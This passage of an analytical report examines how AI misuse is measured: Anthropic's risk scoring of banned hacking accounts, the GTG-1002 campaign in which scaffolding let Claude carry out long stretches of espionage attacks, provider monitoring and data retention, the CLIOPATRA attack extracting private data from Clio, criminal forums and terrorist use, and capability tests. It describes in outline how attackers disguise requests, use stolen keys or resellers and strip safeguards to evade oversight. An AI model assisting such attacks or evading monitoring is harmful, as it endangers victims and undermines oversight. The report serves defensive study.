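The argument for adding the scores instead of multiplying them is weaker than it looks. Anthropic's impact score includes potential consequences, and working malware has plenty of those even when it has no known victim. A sensible impact estimate would therefore be above zero, and multiplying would not erase the risk. A better reason to add is that the estimates are rough. If an investigator scores impact at 5 points when it should be 10, the sum is 5 points too low, but the product is half what it should be.

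The scores rank accounts by how much attention they deserve, but because each score is a sum, it has no direct meaning. An account that scores 60 is not twice as dangerous as one that scores 30, and adding up the scores of all accounts would not give an estimate of how much harm is coming. Guru and colleagues say that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

### From 33% to 56%

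The share of the accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily.

In practice, "medium or higher" mostly means medium. In *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, a security practitioner's discussion of the full Verizon report, Juan Carlos Munera (2026) notes that less than 1% of the 793 accounts in the first 11 months of data rated high or critical. The change was therefore mostly from low to medium. If many accounts had scores near the boundary, a modest rise would have been enough to move them across it.

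Guru and colleagues accept that better detection by Anthropic may also have contributed to the rise. An investigator with better tools sees more of what an account did, and the extra evidence of intent and impact can raise the account's score even if its behaviour has not changed. The study's headline finding that the number of such actors is growing does not follow from these percentages, because they are shares of a selected sample.

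The techniques did change in the expected direction. Between the two halves, use of AI to find accounts inside a breached network rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6% and the development of malicious tools by 12%. The median number of techniques stayed at 16. These changes are small next to the 1.7-fold rise in the share of medium-risk accounts. Attackers probably did shift toward using AI in later stages of their operations, but the jump from 33% to 56% likely exaggerates the shift. Anthropic could check by running its early-2025 detection tools alongside the current ones and comparing only the accounts that the old tools would have caught.

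### Which signals matched the score

Investigators have traditionally judged attackers by their skill and by how many techniques they use. Guru and colleagues found that both were weak indicators of risk. Skill, which Claude graded from each user's prompts and tools, had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score. Squaring these figures shows that each accounts for only 7 or 8% of the variation. A likely reason is that the model now supplies much of the skill. Anthropic's summary of the study, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), reports that the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

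The choice of interface did not help either. Four-fifths of the accounts misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. People who used only the chat window scored about the same as people who used only coding tools, even though the scoring gives coding tools extra points. The chat users must have scored higher on something else, perhaps because only the more alarming chats contained enough detail to be included in the study.

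The stage of the attack was more informative. The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique was as strong a marker. Common activities such as phishing and disguising malicious files were about as frequent among the lowest-risk accounts as among the highest-risk ones.

All these comparisons test signals against a score that Anthropic built partly from the same signals. Skill is part of the threat score, so it would correlate with the total even if it had nothing to do with danger. Guru and colleagues therefore removed skill from the score before calculating the correlation of 0.28. The rank correlation between the scores with and without skill was 0.96, and the top six accounts stayed in the same order. The ranking therefore hardly depends on skill, though it could still be wrong.

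The figure for lateral movement comes from the full score, and Guru and colleagues list lateral movement among the most heavily weighted activities. An investigator who sees someone moving through a victim's network will also naturally rate the impact higher. Some of the gap of nearly ten points therefore comes from the scoring itself. It is still reasonable to think that an intruder inside a network is closer to doing damage than someone writing a tool at home, but that argument doesn't depend on the study. To test it, researchers would need an outcome that isn't part of the score, such as whether a victim later confirmed a breach.

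The way accounts were selected may also have distorted the weak correlations. An unskilled user who did nothing alarming would rarely leave enough evidence to be included, so the unskilled users in the sample are more worrying than unskilled users in general. Skill might predict risk better among everyone who tries to misuse Claude than among these 832 accounts.

### Thirty techniques and a score of 100

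The state-sponsored espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 is the clearest case against judging risk by the number of techniques an account uses. The group, whose campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, nearly twice the median, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used a similar number of techniques and several low-risk accounts used more.

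GTG-1002 stood out for its scaffolding, the code and tools its operators had built around the model. The scaffolding let Claude carry out long stretches of an attack and choose the next step based on what it had found, while people set the strategy and directed the final removal of data.

Suppose two attackers use the same 30 techniques. One asks a chatbot for help with each technique and carries them all out by hand over several weeks. The other has an agent perform them in sequence against many targets. Both have the same ATT&CK profile, because ATT&CK has no entry for using AI to link the steps together. Counting techniques therefore shows which steps AI helps with but misses a large increase in the number of attempts each actor can make, which is a factor in SaferAI's risk formula.

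The score of 100 does not show that Anthropic's method would have identified the group in advance. Anthropic already knew how the campaign had gone when it published the score, and it would probably have changed or dropped a new scoring method that rated its most notorious case as ordinary. Hindsight bias can affect people who design indicators as well as those who judge past warnings.

Better signals may not last long either. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the value of activity inside networks as a marker of high risk was "already eroding" because more attackers were using AI that way. It said scaffolding would be a more durable marker. By September, Anthropic reported that GTG-1002's methods had spread to every class of actor it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, and that publicly downloadable tools reproduced much of the scaffolding.

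A signal that has eroded in this way can still provide early warning. Once every attacker shows it, it can no longer identify the most dangerous one, but its spread is a warning about the whole population of attackers. A provider could therefore keep tracking it as a trend after it stops being useful for choosing which account to investigate.

### What providers cannot see

Even a perfect study of banned accounts would cover only the people a provider had caught. Careful attackers are presumably under-represented, as are those who gave up on Claude because it refused to help. Lateral movement was rare in the study, which may mean that few attackers use AI once inside a network, or that they use another model at that stage.

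Nobody monitors an open-weight model running on an attacker's own machine. The provider of a hosted model sees only the part of an operation that uses its models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes threat actors who use different AI models at different points in their work. One provider might see a translation and another a piece of code, neither of which is alarming by itself.

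Other people's accounts can also hide the user. Anthropic used Clio to find accounts that were reselling access to Claude without permission. In such an account, the provider sees many people's requests mixed together. Stolen API keys, the codes that let a company's software use a model, can also hide who is using it. In a case Anthropic described in September, an attacker used a stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. The requests would have appeared to come from the company that owned the key.

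These gaps make a fall in detected misuse hard to interpret. If Anthropic bans more hackers and then sees fewer, the hackers may have stopped, or they may have moved to a model that nobody monitors. A rise is somewhat easier to trust if detection has not changed.

### The argument over keeping data

Many business customers pay for zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep their prompts or the model's replies after processing them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company's existing safety checks for these customers evaluate each interaction separately, so they cannot connect a question asked on Monday with another asked on Thursday. Tamkin and colleagues excluded organisations with such agreements from Clio.

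In June 2026, Anthropic tried to close this gap with *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), which required every customer of its most capable models to accept 30 days of data retention. Anthropic argued that some attacks are visible only across many requests, for example when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt hoping one will work. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic admitting that the rule would probably be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow.

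Competitors did not follow. In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across a customer's interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. The data stays on systems the customer controls, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys the customer holds. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of a user who asks in one conversation about weaknesses in a company's software and in another about remote access or what security tools can detect.

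Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement under pressure from business customers less than three months after introducing it, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. For organisations that cannot let Anthropic hold their data, the company is introducing a system that continues automated monitoring but lets the retained data stay in the customer's own cloud.

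Both companies now accept that they need some record of past requests and that someone else can hold it. This arrangement should work reasonably well for patterns that someone has already described. It is less suited to finding new ones, because an analyst who receives only a narrow signal cannot browse the conversations for patterns nobody has defined. A provider that relies on it would probably first learn about a new kind of misuse from its other customers, and might not learn about it at all.

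### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and employers' secrets. Monitoring these conversations to catch a small number of offenders exposes everyone to some risk of disclosure. It also draws attention to innocent people, such as the job applicants whom Anthropic's classifiers flagged.

Clio's designers tried to address this by preventing analysts from reading the conversations. When Clio is used for research, the models leave out private details, the software discards groups with too few accounts, and another model removes any description that still contains private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in the final descriptions. These precautions carry no mathematical guarantee, and Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found a way around them in *CLIOPATRA*.

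The researchers assume an attacker who knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the person's disease. The attacker submits conversations designed to be grouped with the target's and to make the summarising model reveal what the target said. The researchers tried this on their own copy of Clio, using invented medical conversations mixed with real ones from a public dataset. In the setting most favourable to the attacker, they extracted the medical history of 65% of the targets, and when the attack produced an answer, it was almost always right. Fewer targets were vulnerable when the system analysed more conversations.

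Anthropic replies that the attack would be extremely difficult against the real system. It analyses a random sample of a very large number of conversations and announces the sampling period only afterwards, so an attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing when they might be sampled or for which study. People also check the results before release. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the data it was about to publish, and they failed.

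Annamalai and colleagues argue that the most important attacker, now that outside researchers can use the tool, is one of those researchers or someone they know, and that the audit left this attacker out. Anthropic considered a malicious researcher and a person who plants conversations, but only separately. A researcher who knew the study's design could tell someone else what to plant and when. The attacker might still need millions of conversations to get enough of them into the sample, so the danger to any particular user is small at present. But this protection depends on the attack requiring a lot of resources, and attacks tend to require fewer over time.

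One alternative is differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the published result would be nearly the same whether or not any one person's data was included. *Urania* (2025) applies it to a system much like Clio, partly by describing groups with keywords that many conversations share. A provider could use this method to publish how often people ask for help with fraud, but not to find a particular fraudster, because it hides whatever is specific to one person.

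When Anthropic's staff use Clio to look for misuse, they work without its strongest privacy protections. They switch off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and they can trace results back to individual accounts. The privacy objection then concerns who may read what. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic said that only a small set of approved reviewers could read retained conversations, normally after an automated flag, and that each access was recorded in a log the reviewers could not alter. Users have to trust the company to follow such rules, and those who do not can switch to an open-weight model.

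## Watching offenders, victims and incidents outside the AI companies

Criminals can leave traces outside the AI companies even when no provider can see their use of AI. They may ask others for advice, attack a server that a researcher is watching, or cheat someone who then calls a hotline. These traces differ in how early they reveal a new misuse and how reliable they are.

### Who hears about it first

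People who read criminals' forums are likely to learn of a new use of AI early, because offenders ask about a tool before they use it and sellers advertise before they have customers. Much of this talk leads to nothing. Extremist magazines, videos and channels also give early signs, but mostly about propaganda, which these groups want the public to see, whereas plans for an attack usually become public only in court.

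Researchers can also set up decoy servers, or honeypots, which look worth attacking but have no legitimate users, so almost anyone who tries to break in is hostile. Honeypots record attacks as they happen, whichever AI model the attacker used. However, they mostly attract automated attacks on large numbers of machines, and an intruder who chooses victims carefully may never touch one. Researchers can also seldom tell from the record of an attack whether AI wrote the code.

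A call to a victims' hotline gives early warning of the threat to people the same offender has not yet reached, even though it may come too late to save the caller's money. Hotline staff can hear of a new kind of scam well before it appears in crime statistics. But callers often cannot tell whether a voice or message came from AI, and many victims are too ashamed to call.

Incident databases usually record misuse later than other sources do. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database collect cases from around the world, largely from press reports. Before a case is included, someone has to notice the harm, connect it with AI and interest a journalist. The databases therefore give poor early warning, but they keep a public record of cases that anyone can count and check.

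### A hundred million posts

Hughes and colleagues conducted the largest study of criminals' own conversations about AI. They used CrimeBB, an archive of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. They searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (writing software by describing it to an AI) and found 808,526 threads. Removing those that began before November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, left 97,895 up to 10 December 2025. When they later extended the period to 10 July 2026, the total was 175,290. This 79% rise in seven months suggests that AI became a much more common subject, unless the archive also took in more forums.

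Software then sorted the first set of threads by subject. Of the 122 subjects it found, 11 concerned AI, and none of these had more than 100 threads in a month. These counts are probably too low, because a subject needed at least ten similar threads and the software left 43.7% of the threads on six boards devoted to AI without a subject. Like the providers' method of grouping conversations, this sorting is weak at finding the rare new use that matters most for early warning.

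The researchers therefore relied mainly on reading. They studied 300 threads chosen at random, 300 spread across the subjects, and 2,603 that an AI model picked out as relevant to AI coding. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions. About four in five of the threads the model picked were relevant, but its more specific labels were nearly always wrong. It marked 106 threads as showing that AI had helped someone overcome a barrier, a count that could have been published as evidence of uplift if nobody had checked it. Its selection also contained many long discussions of coding, although other uses were far more common in the random threads.

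Those other uses were mostly small money-making schemes. Forum members used AI to fill websites with articles to attract advertising, write e-books, promote cryptocurrencies and talk to the targets of romance scams. One seller of fake intimate content claimed to answer customers in a cloned voice in real time. Many of these schemes brought in only a few hundred dollars a week, and most still needed a lot of manual work to edit the text, vary the timing of posts and keep accounts from looking automated.

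For hacking, the researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new software flaw or to improve the harmful part of a malicious program. Experienced programmers said AI saved them time. Beginners did better with ready-made scripts because they could not tell what had gone wrong when the AI's code failed. Special "dark" chatbots for criminals attracted a lot of attention, but few customers were satisfied. The apparent makers of one, tired of press coverage, said it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

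From January 2026, forum members took up AI coding assistants in large numbers, as the software industry was doing, but mostly for the ordinary programming that any online business needs. In the 575 threads the researchers read from this period, a typical complaint was about finishing a project with AI and being unable to make money from it. Members also talked more about banks of mobile phones and rented home internet connections, which make automated accounts look like real people. An analyst worried about large-scale fraud might learn more from the demand for these than from talk about AI.

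Hughes and colleagues also suggest that AI may affect cybercrime most by putting legitimate programmers out of work. Discussion of AI and jobs rose sharply on the forums from mid-2025. If unemployed programmers turn to crime, the number of capable offenders will grow even if AI doesn't directly help any of them. Employment figures would then provide the leading indicator, but nobody collects them to track cybercrime.

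### What silence means

Much of this evidence is what forum members did not say. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI had transformed hacking, someone would be selling tools or guides for the new techniques, as criminals have done with earlier ones. The argument is reasonable, because a hacker who could prove such a success would gain customers and prestige.

But discussion of a misuse can also decline because the method works. Discussion of AI-written articles peaked soon after ChatGPT appeared and then declined steadily. Hughes and colleagues think this may be because the method worked, so people learned it and stopped asking. Discussion of criminal chatbots has also declined, since early 2024, but they think this is because the products disappointed. Both explanations fit what people wrote, but the two declines look much the same on a graph. The number of threads about a misuse is therefore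 a poor indicator unless someone also reads them.

Prices may be more informative. Forum members sell AI-generated sexual images of people who did not consent, and one 2023 advertisement offered them for a dollar each. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices to see how well providers' safeguards work. Prices fall when anyone can make the images with an ordinary app, because few people will then pay a specialist. They also fall when more specialists compete, so an analyst would need to count the sellers too.

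### Doubts on 21 forums

*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) studied a much smaller sample that included forums open only to vetted members. The researchers worked with Flare Systems, a company that monitors criminal forums. Its search tool returned 12,707 threads about AI and its malicious uses from January to July 2025. The researchers kept 163, containing 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors on 21 forums.

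They left out sexual images, automated cryptocurrency trading and bare lists of free AI tools. These exclusions suited a study of how an innovation spreads among cybercriminals, but removed some of the activity most similar to the small schemes in which Hughes and colleagues found AI most useful. The sample is therefore better evidence about hacking and organised fraud than about criminal use of AI in general.

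The most common theme was the misuse of ordinary commercial models, which made up 24.4% of what the researchers coded. ChatGPT came up in 32 of the 61 conversations on legal tools, DeepSeek in 17 and Claude in 12. Forum members liked open-weight models because they had fewer restrictions and nobody monitored them, but complained that these models were much less capable. Members also mentioned 27 products made for criminals, only six of which came up more than twice.

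Worries and doubts made up another 17.6%. Half of these came from people who thought AI was overrated because it wrote code full of mistakes or could not manage complicated tasks. Others complained that AI-written posts were ruining the forums. Some feared for their own security because they assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic worked with the police, so they warned each other to disguise their requests. They also distrusted the criminal products, since a seller could build in a way to steal whatever the buyer stole. A few rejected AI entirely.

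Complaints like this are useful for early warning because they reveal an obstacle. If experienced members stop saying that the code fails, the obstacle may be disappearing. But some of the scorn is self-interested. One malware author who belittled AI added, "I am probably trying to protect my job out here".

### Where offenders are on the curve

Dupont and colleagues judge how far AI has spread among offenders using diffusion of innovations, a theory the sociologist Everett Rogers developed in the 1960s. A few people adopt a new idea at first, then many adopt it within a short time, and the last holdouts follow slowly, so the total number of adopters traces an S-shaped curve over time. Rogers divided adopters into five groups by when they adopt.

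| Group | Share of all eventual adopters | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Early adopters | 13.5% | 16% |
| Early majority | 34% | 50% |
| Late majority | 34% | 84% |
| Laggards | 16% | 100% |

The share of adopters in each group comes from a bell curve of adoption times, divided at the average, one standard deviation on either side of it, and two standard deviations before it. Real innovations only roughly match these shares. Innovators will try almost anything, so their enthusiasm for a tool is weak evidence. Early adopters are choosier and their peers respect them, so an analyst should pay attention when they approve of a tool. In March 2025, members of Exploit, an elite forum, asked for a section devoted to AI, and the administrators created one.

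Dupont and colleagues concluded that in the first half of 2025, malicious use of AI was still at the stage of experimental curiosity and limited to a small core of innovators. Hughes and colleagues observed widespread use of coding assistants from January 2026, which suggests that this stage was short, at least for ordinary programming.

The curve is much easier to draw afterwards than to predict. Suppose that 50 members of a forum use AI for fraud. If 1,000 will eventually do so, adoption has reached 5% and most of the growth is still to come. If only 100 ever will, adoption has reached 50% and will soon slow down. The 50 users look the same today in either case, so an analyst has to ask why people adopt the tool. Rogers' theory suggests checking whether it has a clear advantage over existing methods, fits users' needs and values, is easy to understand and try out, and gives results that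 others can see.

Criminals fall short on several of these. Those who succeed have good reason to hide their results, so others learn less from them, and people who fear a police trap are reluctant to try a stranger's product. Dupont and colleagues propose that the police exploit this distrust by flooding markets with fake tools and planting stories of AI users who got caught. That might slow adoption, but it would also make the forums unreliable as evidence. Undercover analysts already post there to keep up their false identities, and they may have written some of the messages in the study.

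### The news presenters who did not catch on

Terrorism is a good test of whether early adoption predicts what comes next, because observers were looking for terrorist use of AI from the start. In November 2023 Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, reported that extremists were experimenting with generative AI. The most striking experiments came in 2024, when Islamic State Khorasan Province, an Islamic State branch based in Afghanistan, used AI-generated news bulletins to claim attacks in March and May.

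*Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) found that by September 2025 other groups had not copied the idea much, and the original group had not kept using it much either, contrary to what many people would have expected. Extremists still made most of their propaganda by traditional means. Far-right groups used AI images more widely, but AI content appeared in only about 2% of X posts by a range of British far-right groups and personalities between January and May 2025.

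Wells compares terrorists with organised criminals, who took up AI faster. He thinks that ideology may hold some terrorist groups back and that others may be satisfied with the methods they have. Another likely reason is that fraudsters soon find out whether AI brings in more money, while propagandists can rarely tell whether a synthetic presenter won anyone over. Lack of money or skill does not explain the difference well, since many AI tools are free and easy to use. Content moderation does not explain it well either, because plenty of extremist material made without AI still gets through.

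A single spectacular use is therefore a weak signal. It shows that a group can do something and wanted people to notice, as any propaganda department would. Repeated use is better evidence, particularly if it continues after the novelty has worn off. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published in July 2026, still treats the May 2024 bulletin as an early example of a shift and predicts that synthetic narrators will replace human ones. That may still happen, but it has been slow for a technique that already worked two years earlier.

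### Terrorism in 2026

More serious uses have attracted less notice. CSIS describes a charge sheet that Indian investigators filed in May 2026 over a bombing in Delhi the previous November. The investigators allege that the main suspect, who had links to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making an explosive device. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism also found the cell had used ChatGPT in this way. Monitoring extremist media would not have revealed this use, and the charge sheet came about six months after the fatal bombing.

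The suspect sought help from AI before a deadly attack but was also watching videos, so the case doesn't establish how much the AI's help mattered. Wells had found the same problem in three incidents from the first half of 2025, in Las Vegas, Finland and New York. AI did not appear to provide anything in those incidents that the person would have struggled to get elsewhere.

Wells predicted that AI would turn up more often in terrorism cases simply because more people were using chatbots instead of search engines. The cases since then fit his prediction. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* opens with a teenager who was arrested in Montreal in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack and who, according to the police, "is alleged to have used artificial intelligence". If half of all teenagers use chatbots every week, about half of teenage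 plotters would use them too, even if AI were no help. A rise in such cases is therefore a warning only if it outpaces the rise in ordinary use, or if the plots become more competent.

Analysts disagree about how much difference AI has made so far. CSIS expects a modest increase in the competence of less skilled attackers, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, argues that AI is starting to alter how extremists operate, though the full effects may take years to observe. The strongest and most recent challenge to the idea of slow adoption is *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), which reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, has integrated AI into its combat and day-to-day operations.

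This kind of integration is repeated, practical use, which the news presenters never led to. It would also surprise anyone who expected wealthier or more media-conscious groups to go first. The older finding that adoption was slow was probably right for propaganda up to 2025, but is no longer safe to apply to terrorist groups in general. Finding out whether AI has made Boko Haram more deadly would require comparing its attacks before and after it began using AI.

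CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported in October 2026 that three in five models had failed a safety test by Tech Against Terrorism. The result shows that an extremist who wants help from an AI model could easily find it, but it is not evidence of what terrorists actually do.

### What the press noticed in 2023

Incident records offer a broader view because they cover every kind of offender. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to organise them, covers 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, used a tool that scans millions of news and social media sources, then searched by hand for more cases. They sorted the cases by tactic and, where the reports allowed, by goal.

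Nearly nine in ten cases exploited normal abilities of AI systems, such as imitating a voice or producing text in bulk. The rest were attacks on AI systems themselves, almost all of them demonstrations by researchers. The only two real attacks among the cases were a tool that let artists sabotage models trained on their work without permission and a chatbot without the usual restrictions.

The most common tactic was impersonation, usually with cloned voices or fake video. In one case, a finance worker transferred $25 million after a video call with AI-generated copies of several colleagues. Influencing public opinion was the most frequent goal, at 27%, followed by making money from products and services at 21% and fraud at 18%. Terrorism and cyberattacks each accounted for less than 2%. These percentages count each tactic separately, so a case with three tactics counts more than a case with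 one.

Marchal and colleagues concluded that most misuse took little technical skill, and that is still true of many newer cases. The Delhi suspect allegedly asked an ordinary chatbot, and the dating-app studio used no new technique. But most misuse could become much more dangerous while still taking little skill, because the abilities that anyone can easily use keep growing. In 2023 they included imitating a voice, and by 2026 they included running a software agent for hours with downloadable tools much like those of the espionage group GTG-1002.

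Press reports undercount cyberattacks that use AI. Marchal and colleagues counted three in 15 months, while Anthropic's later study covered 832 accounts banned for malicious hacking in a year. Hackers' use of AI has probably grown, but we can't tell by how much from these two figures. Journalists write about deepfakes of politicians because everyone can see them, but hacking victims rarely learn what software the intruder used. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that their data probably omit covert and less visible harms.

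### Why forums and providers disagree

The forum studies and the providers' reports seem to disagree sharply. Anthropic reported that attackers were using AI in later and more dangerous stages of their work, while Hughes and colleagues advised policymakers "don't panic". Much of the disagreement comes from what each side counts. For example, if one person uses AI to send scam messages to 100,000 people, of whom 300 pay and 30 call a hotline, the count could be 1, 100,000, 300 or 30.

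| Who is counting | What they record (all figures invented) |
|---|---|
| A researcher reading forums | Nothing, if the scammer keeps quiet |
| A provider | 1 banned account, or none if the model was open-weight |
| A researcher with decoy inboxes | 40 messages |
| A victims' hotline | 30 calls |
| An incident database | 1 entry, if a newspaper covers the story |

If the scammer doubles the number of messages, the decoys and the hotline will probably record about twice as much activity, and the other three will record no change. If ten beginners try the same scam and fail, the provider may ban ten accounts and the forum may fill with complaints, while the hotline receives no calls.

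Open forums and AI providers' records also cover different people. Forums attract those who want company, customers or advice. A state espionage group needs none of these, so it has no reason to post there, but it can still appear among a provider's banned accounts. Providers may miss anyone who follows the forums' advice to disguise requests.

Timing accounts for some of the gap. The conversations Dupont and colleagues studied ended in July 2025, while Anthropic's accounts run to March 2026, when the models were considerably better. Timing cannot explain all of it, because the later threads that Hughes and colleagues read extend to July 2026 and still show little benefit for beginners.

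Everyone involved also has reasons to slant what they say. Hughes and colleagues point out that security companies gain from presenting small experiments as a major trend. Dupont and colleagues give the example of a 2025 report from MIT's Sloan School of Management that linked 80% of ransomware to AI, a figure that security professionals quickly debunked. A provider that publishes an alarming case shows that it is vigilant and that its model is powerful, but also admits that criminals got past its safeguards. Sellers on the forums exaggerate, while successful offenders say little. Academics are not neutral either, since a study that disproves exaggerated claims also attracts attention.

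Allowing for these differences, the two sides agree more than they first appear to. Most of the accounts in Anthropic's study were used to develop malware, but that malware mostly did what existing programs already do, and forum members say they prefer the existing programs. Both findings would be true if many people ask AI for malware but few gain much from it.

The sources disagree mainly about people with little skill. Anthropic's figures suggest that the model makes up for this, but beginners on the forums mostly gave up or made no progress. Anthropic could see what these users attempted but often not whether it worked, and the forum researchers may have missed beginners who succeeded and had no reason to post.

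### What would settle it

To resolve the dispute, researchers need to know the results of attacks by people whose skill they can judge independently. The best source would be computers and chat logs that police seize from arrested offenders. These would show what someone could do before using AI, what they asked the AI for, and whether its help led to a successful attack. Arrested offenders are probably less careful than those who aren't caught, but this bias would affect both those who used AI and those who did not, so comparing the two groups would still be useful.

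Firms that investigate computer break-ins could also test whether AI helps beginners. They could take a random sample of incidents, record any signs of AI use and grade each attacker's skill by the mistakes they made. If AI does help beginners, investigators should increasingly find unskilled intruders reaching stages of an attack that only skilled ones used to reach. Otherwise, unskilled intruders should keep failing at the same stages as before. People on both sides of the question could agree on these predictions before anyone looks at the data.

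Payments measure fraud more directly than posts or accounts do. Dupont and colleagues cite early evidence from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, that AI tools significantly increase the scale and profitability of online scams. This supports the view that AI matters most in fraud, but the scammers who buy AI tools may already have had larger and better-run operations. Chainalysis could check by tracking scammers' income from before they bought the tools until some months afterwards, and comparing it with that of similar scammers who never bought any.

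## Measuring what models can do before anyone misuses them

Forum posts, hotline calls and banned accounts all come after someone has at least tried to misuse AI. A developer can test a model before anyone outside the company has used it, so tests could give a much earlier warning.

Evaluators mainly use three methods: benchmarks, uplift trials and forecasts. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme, and it can show that a model has an ability. In an uplift trial, evaluators give some people AI and others only the internet, then compare how well they do the same job. This can show that people are able to use the model's knowledge. A forecast extends past results to estimate when models will gain an ability. Benchmarks are quick enough to run on every new model, but a high score is weak evidence that someone could use the model to commit a crime. Trials are more realistic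 but much slower.

### When models outgrow the test

Benchmarks used to be reassuring because models did worse on them than experts, and a model that knows less than a working virologist is unlikely to turn a beginner into one. In virology, that changed in early 2025. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about solving practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on the same questions they answered. SecureBio, which helped to create the test, has since examined an unreleased model that beat all the experts.

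A test stops giving warnings once models have solved most of it. Cybench, one of the two hacking tests in SaferAI's risk models, is close to that point. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* puts scores at 10% in early 2024 and 82% in November 2025, with the big rise in the second half of 2025. Most models still scored below 25% in late 2024, so anyone extending the trend then would have expected slow progress.

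In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They found that many biology tasks no longer distinguished between models, but a set of hard tasks still did. Recent gains came mostly from these hard tasks, which are also the ones linked in theory to real-world risks. Evaluators would therefore do better to track results on the hard tasks than the average score.

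Developers are also writing new tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three that OpenAI used in November. In one, which used 21 results from seven academics, the model had to estimate how likely unpublished experiments were to support particular hypotheses. In the others, it had to invent methods for computational biology and carry out simulated laboratory work. These tasks are closer to real research than exam questions are, but it is less clear what score should cause alarm, because legitimate science needs the same abilities.

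### Advice for fraudsters

The largest public test of AI's usefulness for fraud is *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Security Institute, a British government body. It reports 20,088 evaluations of 14 models, covering romance scams, impersonation of company bosses and identity theft. An AI model scored each answer out of six on two measures, using criteria that police and policy specialists helped design. Actionability measured how ready the answer was for use in a fraud, and information access measured how far it went beyond an ordinary web search.

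Models scored one or two on actionability in 88.5% of responses, which means they refused or offered only generalities. They scored that low on information access in 67.5% of responses. The choice of model affected actionability more than anything else the researchers varied, but newer and larger models were not consistently more helpful. Two open-weight models with their safeguards removed gave ready-to-use material, or better, in 22.5% of their responses, compared with 5.6% across all models.

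The AI Security Institute's summary for general readers, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, attributes the most helpful answers almost entirely to open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. The paper's numbers don't quite support this. If every model gave the same number of answers, the two uncensored models would account for only about 3.2 of the 5.6 percentage points. Much of the rest must have come from models that still had their original safeguards, though some of those safeguards may have been weak.

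The test has a drawback as an early warning, because a low score may mean either that the model could not help or that it refused to. Only inability is reassuring about the future, since people can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model. Evaluators who want a leading indicator should therefore report separate results for models without safeguards.

Another limitation is that the test measured advice, whereas many fraudsters need a model to do the work. The dating-app studio needed Claude to write its messages, and testing how well a model explains romance scams would not have detected that use. Mai and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. They tested only text, although much reported AI fraud involves images and video, and they relied on experts to judge what a web search would find instead of having people search. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages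 are more useful as a baseline for later tests than as a description of current risk.

### Beginners with and without AI

Researchers who study forums and those who study banned accounts disagree about whether AI makes up for a lack of hacking skill. A trial can address this directly because the researchers know how skilled the participants are. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, is named after the slang for unskilled attackers who rely on other people's programs. It introduces a benchmark of eight tasks that a novice might attempt and tests ten models from mid-2025. Most of the models wrote complete, working code, and they rarely refused when the work came in small steps.

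The researchers then had 38 novices make 101 attempts at the tasks. Those with AI-written code got an average of 0.88 steps further than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71), and did better in seven of the eight tasks. In a second analysis, which compared results task by task, a novice with the code had a 59% chance of outdoing one without it. The interval of 46% to 72% included 50%, which would mean no difference, so this result was not statistically significant. AI probably helped these novices a little, but eight tasks are too few to show that it would help with other tasks.

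Weaker participants gained more. On average, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers. Part of this gain may be chance, because people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time even without help.

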